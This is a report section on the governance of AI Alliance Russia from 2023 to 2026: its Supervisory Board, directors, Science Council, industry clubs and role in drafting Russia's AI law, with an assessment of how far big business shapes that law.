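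## The Supervisory Board, director, Science Council and industry clubs, 2023–2026

By law, the general meeting of members is the Alliance's highest body, but the Supervisory Board is far more visible in the Alliance's announcements, and the board chose the current director. Alexander Vedyakhin, first deputy chairman of Sberbank's management board, was chairing the Supervisory Board in March 2025 and still held the post in July 2026.

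Only two other members can be named, both from early 2024. According to Skoltech, Alexander Krainov, Yandex's director for AI development, was on the board that February. Artem Petrov, who ran Rusagro's technology subsidiary, Rusagro Tech, was on it by April. AI Alliance Russia's English home page still lists Petrov as a board member, but next to a comment at least two years old, so he may have left since. Rusagro joined the alliance in November 2022 and had a seat within a year and a half, alongside founders such as Sberbank and Yandex. It is unclear whether every member company has a seat or whether all votes count equally.

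The three known members ranked below the chief executives of their groups. In March 2021, by contrast, the Alliance had quoted Gref and the heads of RDIF and MTS after a board meeting. The chief executives may now meet separately, as the heads of member companies did the day T-Bank joined in August 2024.

Vedyakhin is also the Alliance's main spokesman. In July 2026, he attended the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, and AI Alliance Russia posted seven news items about his remarks there. The English site dates three of them to June, before the conference. He spoke for both Sberbank and the Alliance. The item about his interview with the Chinese outlet GeekPark presented Sberbank's language model GigaChat 3.5 Ultra as the highlight of the Russian exhibition, though in another interview he praised open-source work by Yandex and T-Bank.

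He still held his Sberbank post on 27 November 2026, when he summed up a day of the AI Journey conference (Осипов, 2026, *AI Journey. Итог дня*). There is no sign that he had stepped down as chair of the Alliance's board.

### From Bulatov to Vorobyova

Kirill Bulatov was still director on 1 July 2021, when he commented on the first AI Russia Awards. It is unclear how long he stayed after that, or whether anyone else ran the Alliance's staff before March 2025. The Alliance did not name a predecessor when it announced the next known director.

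AI Alliance Russia announced the appointment of Valeria Vorobyova on 24 March 2025. She came from the Ministry of Economic Development, where she had headed the department of strategic development and innovation since 2022. According to the Alliance, she had overseen the development of the national AI strategy and the federal AI project, and coordinated state institutions that support innovation. Her department also drafted bills, including the law on technology policy that parliament adopted in December 2024.

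The original strategy dates from 2019, three years before she took up that post, so she must have worked on the revised version. The Alliance hired an official who had helped run the policy its members wanted to influence. She knew the ministry's staff and procedures, which would be useful to an association that spends much of its time on legislation. A board of company representatives appointed her, but it is unclear who proposed her, and her background does not prove that the government chose her.

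Her links with the state remained visible. In December 2025, she received a presidential certificate of honour for her professional achievements. AI Alliance Russia's *CEO of the AI Alliance Awarded a Certificate of Honor* (2025) lists her civil-service rank, state counsellor second class, beside her title at the association.

The Alliance gave its new director two main tasks: coordinating the members' efforts to bring generative AI into business more quickly, and developing international cooperation through the AI Alliance Network.

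The network brings together national and industry associations, including the Russian Alliance. Its largest known project is AI Horizons, a study of the future of AI. According to AI Alliance Russia's *The International AI Alliance is holding a series of foresight sessions* (2025), the Russian government ran the study's discussion sessions through an agency, SAPFIR, and the network took part. Researchers met in Morocco, the Middle East, China and Serbia in April and May 2025. Andrey Neznamov of Sberbank, who also chairs the Ethics Commission, opened the Middle Eastern session on the network's behalf. The project eventually involved more than 270 researchers from 36 countries. Бурков, in *Искусственный интеллект в России, международный форсайт, Альянс БРИКС по развитию ИИ*, reported that Vladimir Putin had announced a BRICS alliance on AI. This was probably the same network, because associations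 from China, India, Brazil and South Africa helped launch the network.

Vorobyova was still in office on 4 December 2026, when Kommersant published *Если случится утечка, экономии не будет*, an interview with her and Anna Kulashova, a vice-president of Kaspersky Lab. The newspaper called Vorobyova general director, while the Alliance's English texts use both "director" and "CEO" for the same post.

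The interview was about a framework that the Alliance and Kaspersky Lab were developing to assess how safely companies use AI. Vorobyova said that Russian companies differed greatly in their technology, management and security, so advice on introducing AI safely needed to reach as many of them as possible. When the interviewer suggested that the Alliance had started the project and brought in Kaspersky Lab, she replied that it was not yet clear who had brought in whom. A member company may therefore be able to start a joint project without waiting for the board or staff to propose one.

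Vorobyova has at least two deputies, Kulbyatsky and Nikita Khudov, but it is unclear how the two divide their work. Khudov, the deputy CEO, moderated the June 2026 meetup on the financial effect of AI and was one of its main speakers.

### The Science Council

In February 2024, the Alliance set up the Science Council, a permanent panel of AI researchers. For its members, the Alliance looked for research supervisors whose students had published at the world's leading AI conferences. It also considered candidates' teaching and their part in projects of wider benefit to science and society. The publication test is fairly objective, but it is unclear who applied the criteria.

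Skoltech listed eight members, including the chair:

- Alexander Krainov of Yandex, the chair;
- Alexander Gasnikov of Skoltech and Innopolis University;
- Ivan Oseledets, a Skoltech professor and director of the Artificial Intelligence Research Institute (AIRI);
- Evgeny Burnaev, head of Skoltech's Applied AI Center and a researcher at AIRI;
- Alexey Shpilman, who ran Gazprom Neft's AI development programmes;
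- Valentin Malykh of MTS AI;
- Alexey Naumov and Anton Konushin, whose employers Skoltech did not give.

At least three of the eight worked for founders of the Alliance or their subsidiaries. Some of them were also active academics. Malykh, for example, had written more than 100 papers and taught at three universities, according to MTS AI.

The Science Council is advisory and has no known power to make decisions for the Alliance, control money or bind member companies. Its job is to bring together researchers' views on AI policy, recommend ways to support research, and build links with businesses and foreign scientists.

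Krainov was a member of the Science Council, the Supervisory Board and the Ethics Commission. His membership of both the council and the board should help the scientists' advice reach the companies, but he is also a member company's executive who leads a council that is supposed to represent researchers.

When the council was created, Vedyakhin said it would help young researchers and "systematize AI research activities". Two months later, he announced a database of Russian AI publications, which the Alliance opened to users in December 2024. It covers papers by Russian authors at leading conferences and in indexed journals, and users can sort them by institution. Vedyakhin said the state, businesses and research institutes needed these statistics but had no access to them. The database fits the council's purpose, but it is unclear whether the council proposed it.

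The council's recommendations and current membership are unknown. The members' posts have changed since 2024. By October 2026, Oseledets was dean of the AI faculty at Moscow State University as well as head of AIRI, according to *Иван Оселедец* (Склюев, 2026).

### Six industry clubs

The industry clubs bring the Alliance's members together with other organisations in the same sector. In July 2026, the Alliance counted six clubs, only one of which has a known chair. Vedyakhin said the clubs were developing common approaches and standards for using AI.

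| Club | First known date | Chair | Known work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agriculture | July 2023 | Unclear | Metrics and a website for testing AI models used in farming |
| Healthcare | February 2024 | Unclear | Introduction of AI in medicine |
| ICT | April 2026 | Rostelecom | Infrastructure standards, a method for measuring effects, a study of the computing market |
| Finance | By July 2026 | Unclear | Probably a method for measuring the financial effect of AI |
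| Transport and logistics | By July 2026 | Unclear | Possibly grew out of the working group that Aeroflot had joined by June 2025 |
| Construction | By July 2026 | Unclear | Unclear |

The agriculture club was involved in government policy from its first months. In November 2023, the Alliance launched a website where farming businesses could assess their machine-learning models against common metrics. The Alliance said the project carried out a presidential instruction for businesses to adopt a system for assessing Russian AI products. Agriculture was the pilot, and the Alliance planned to use the same method in other industries.

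The healthcare club was meant to help hospitals, research institutes and developers reach joint decisions. Pavel Pugachev, a deputy health minister, welcomed it and said the industry needed common positions on regulation. He also wanted constant monitoring of medical devices that use AI.

The most concrete result in finance is a common method for measuring how much money AI earns or saves. At AI Journey in November 2025, 11 organisations signed a memorandum recognising the method. Five were the financial companies now known to be Alliance members. The other six included Gazprombank, the state development corporation VEB.RF and the insurer VSK.

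Companies have good reason to want a common method, because their gains from AI are hard to compare if each company decides for itself which savings to credit to AI. At the June 2026 meetup, the Alliance cited industry estimates that systematic use of AI could cut costs by up to 40%. It also put Sberbank's annual gain from AI at 475 billion roubles, based on public data and company reports. However, companies that want to report large gains helped to develop the shared method. The Alliance is now working on a version for all sectors, the AI Financial Impact Atlas (AFIINA).

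### How the ICT club began

The information and communications technology (ICT) club is the clearest example of how a club is meant to work. Rostelecom chaired its first meeting, in Moscow on 22 April 2026. According to AI Alliance Russia, the country's largest telecommunications companies took part: Rostelecom, VimpelCom, MTS, MegaFon and T2. Equipment or software suppliers and data-centre operators also sent representatives. The aim was to establish a single sector-wide position on AI.

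Dariy Khalitov of Rostelecom opened the meeting and said the club would help companies overcome new barriers to using AI. The Alliance calls him "Deputy President and Chairman of the Management Board" in its English text. This is probably a mistranslation of a Russian title for the deputy to the person who is both President and Chairman.

The participants discussed four subjects: bringing the industry into line with government policy, building trusted AI infrastructure, setting data-centre standards for AI, and creating industry databases for training Russian models. They then agreed on a plan for 2026 with three pieces of work:

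- compile standards and set requirements for AI infrastructure;
- publish a method for assessing the effects of AI in the industry;
- analyse the Russian market for computing power.

The plan would help companies decide where to build data centres or rent computing power. It could also benefit the companies that wrote it. For example, if the club's infrastructure requirements became a condition for state contracts, they could favour the large operators that already met them. There is no evidence that this has happened. The Alliance's English news page, which runs to August 2026, has no item on any of the three results.

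The first subject on the agenda also shows that the club was meant both to give companies a common voice in dealing with the government and to help the government bring them into line with its policy.

### The national prize and other work with ministries

The Alliance's best-known joint project with the state is the AI Leaders national prize. The Alliance and Digital Economy, a non-profit organisation, launched it in September 2023 on Putin's instruction. At AI Journey that November, three scientists, five companies and nine regions won in their respective categories. Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Chernyshenko and the digital minister, Maksut Shadaev, attended the ceremony.

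It is unclear who paid for the prize. AI Alliance Russia described it as having the government's support, which could mean money or only official backing. Even if the government paid, the money could have gone through Digital Economy. The prize therefore does not disprove Bulatov's 2020 statement that the Alliance took no state funds.

Other projects depended on ministries and regulators too. The Ministry of Science and Higher Education agreed to the method for the Alliance's university rating. The federal export control service signed the Alliance's declaration on responsible AI exports in November 2023, alongside six companies or groups, three of them from the Sberbank group. Alliance companies worked with the publisher Prosveshchenie on AI textbooks for grades 5 to 9. The Ministry of Education put the books on its federal list, so schools could use them from September 2026.

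### The AI bill and the presidential commission

In July 2026, AI Alliance Russia said that it had played a "key role" in drafting Russia's AI bill by presenting a joint position on behalf of business. In the same announcement, Vedyakhin described the role slightly more modestly, as "important". The Alliance did not identify any clause that its members had written or changed, so its influence on the text is hard to judge.

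It also said that the heads of member companies belonged to the "Presidential AI Task Force" and led its key working groups. This is almost certainly the presidential commission on the development of AI technologies. Балакирев (2026) reported in *Путин включил Чернышенко в состав комиссии по вопросам ИИ вместо Григоренко* that the commission was formed in February 2026 and included representatives of Sberbank and Yandex.

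According to the Kremlin's *Заседание Комиссии по вопросам развития технологий искусственного интеллекта* (2026), the commission held its second meeting on 15 July. Maxim Oreshkin, a deputy head of the presidential administration, and Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Grigorenko chaired it. Gref attended, as did Tatyana Kim, the head of the online marketplace Wildberries, which is not a known member of the Alliance. The Alliance was right that its members had seats on the commission, but they were not the only companies there. It is unclear which working groups the Alliance's members led.

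Putin made Chernyshenko co-chair in a decree published on 26 November 2026, replacing Grigorenko, who had left the government. The appointment may help the Alliance, since Chernyshenko had attended the signing of the Code of Ethics in 2021, the accession of five new members in 2022, the prize ceremony in 2023 and the signing of the declaration on generative AI in 2024.

### The case for and against business influence

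Vedyakhin argues that including large companies in the drafting of AI law brings their best practices into public policy. There is a good case for this, because these companies build and use AI systems on a large scale and may notice sooner than officials that a rule is unclear or technically impossible to follow. A single position from them also saves the government from reconciling many separate requests.

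But the companies will also have to obey the rules they help to write, so they have an interest in making them light. They might also accept demanding rules that smaller competitors could not afford to meet. All the known members are large organisations, so what is presented as the position of "business" may leave out start-ups. It also does not represent people who use AI services or whose data the companies hold. The Alliance's 2021 objection to an off switch for recommendation algorithms shows the risk.

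In its 2026 sanctions statement, Canada expressed nearly the opposite concern, that the state directs Russia's AI sector. Both could be true, since the presidential commission and the clubs let companies lobby officials and let officials give companies tasks, as with the agricultural testing system.

Sberbank's role in the Alliance may make it hard for outsiders to tell whether the Alliance is presenting a position its members share or one that mainly suits the bank. Sberbank executives chair the Supervisory Board and the Ethics Commission, and the Alliance makes many of its main announcements at the bank's AI Journey conference. In February 2026, the Alliance's English news page carried a summary of Sberbank's research results for the previous year.

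Other companies also have important roles, which give them influence over particular subjects. Krainov of Yandex chaired the Science Council when it was formed, Rostelecom chairs the ICT club, and Alfa-Bank and Kaspersky Lab are working with the Alliance on risk and security. It is unclear from these roles whether the Supervisory Board has ever overruled Sberbank, or how often.
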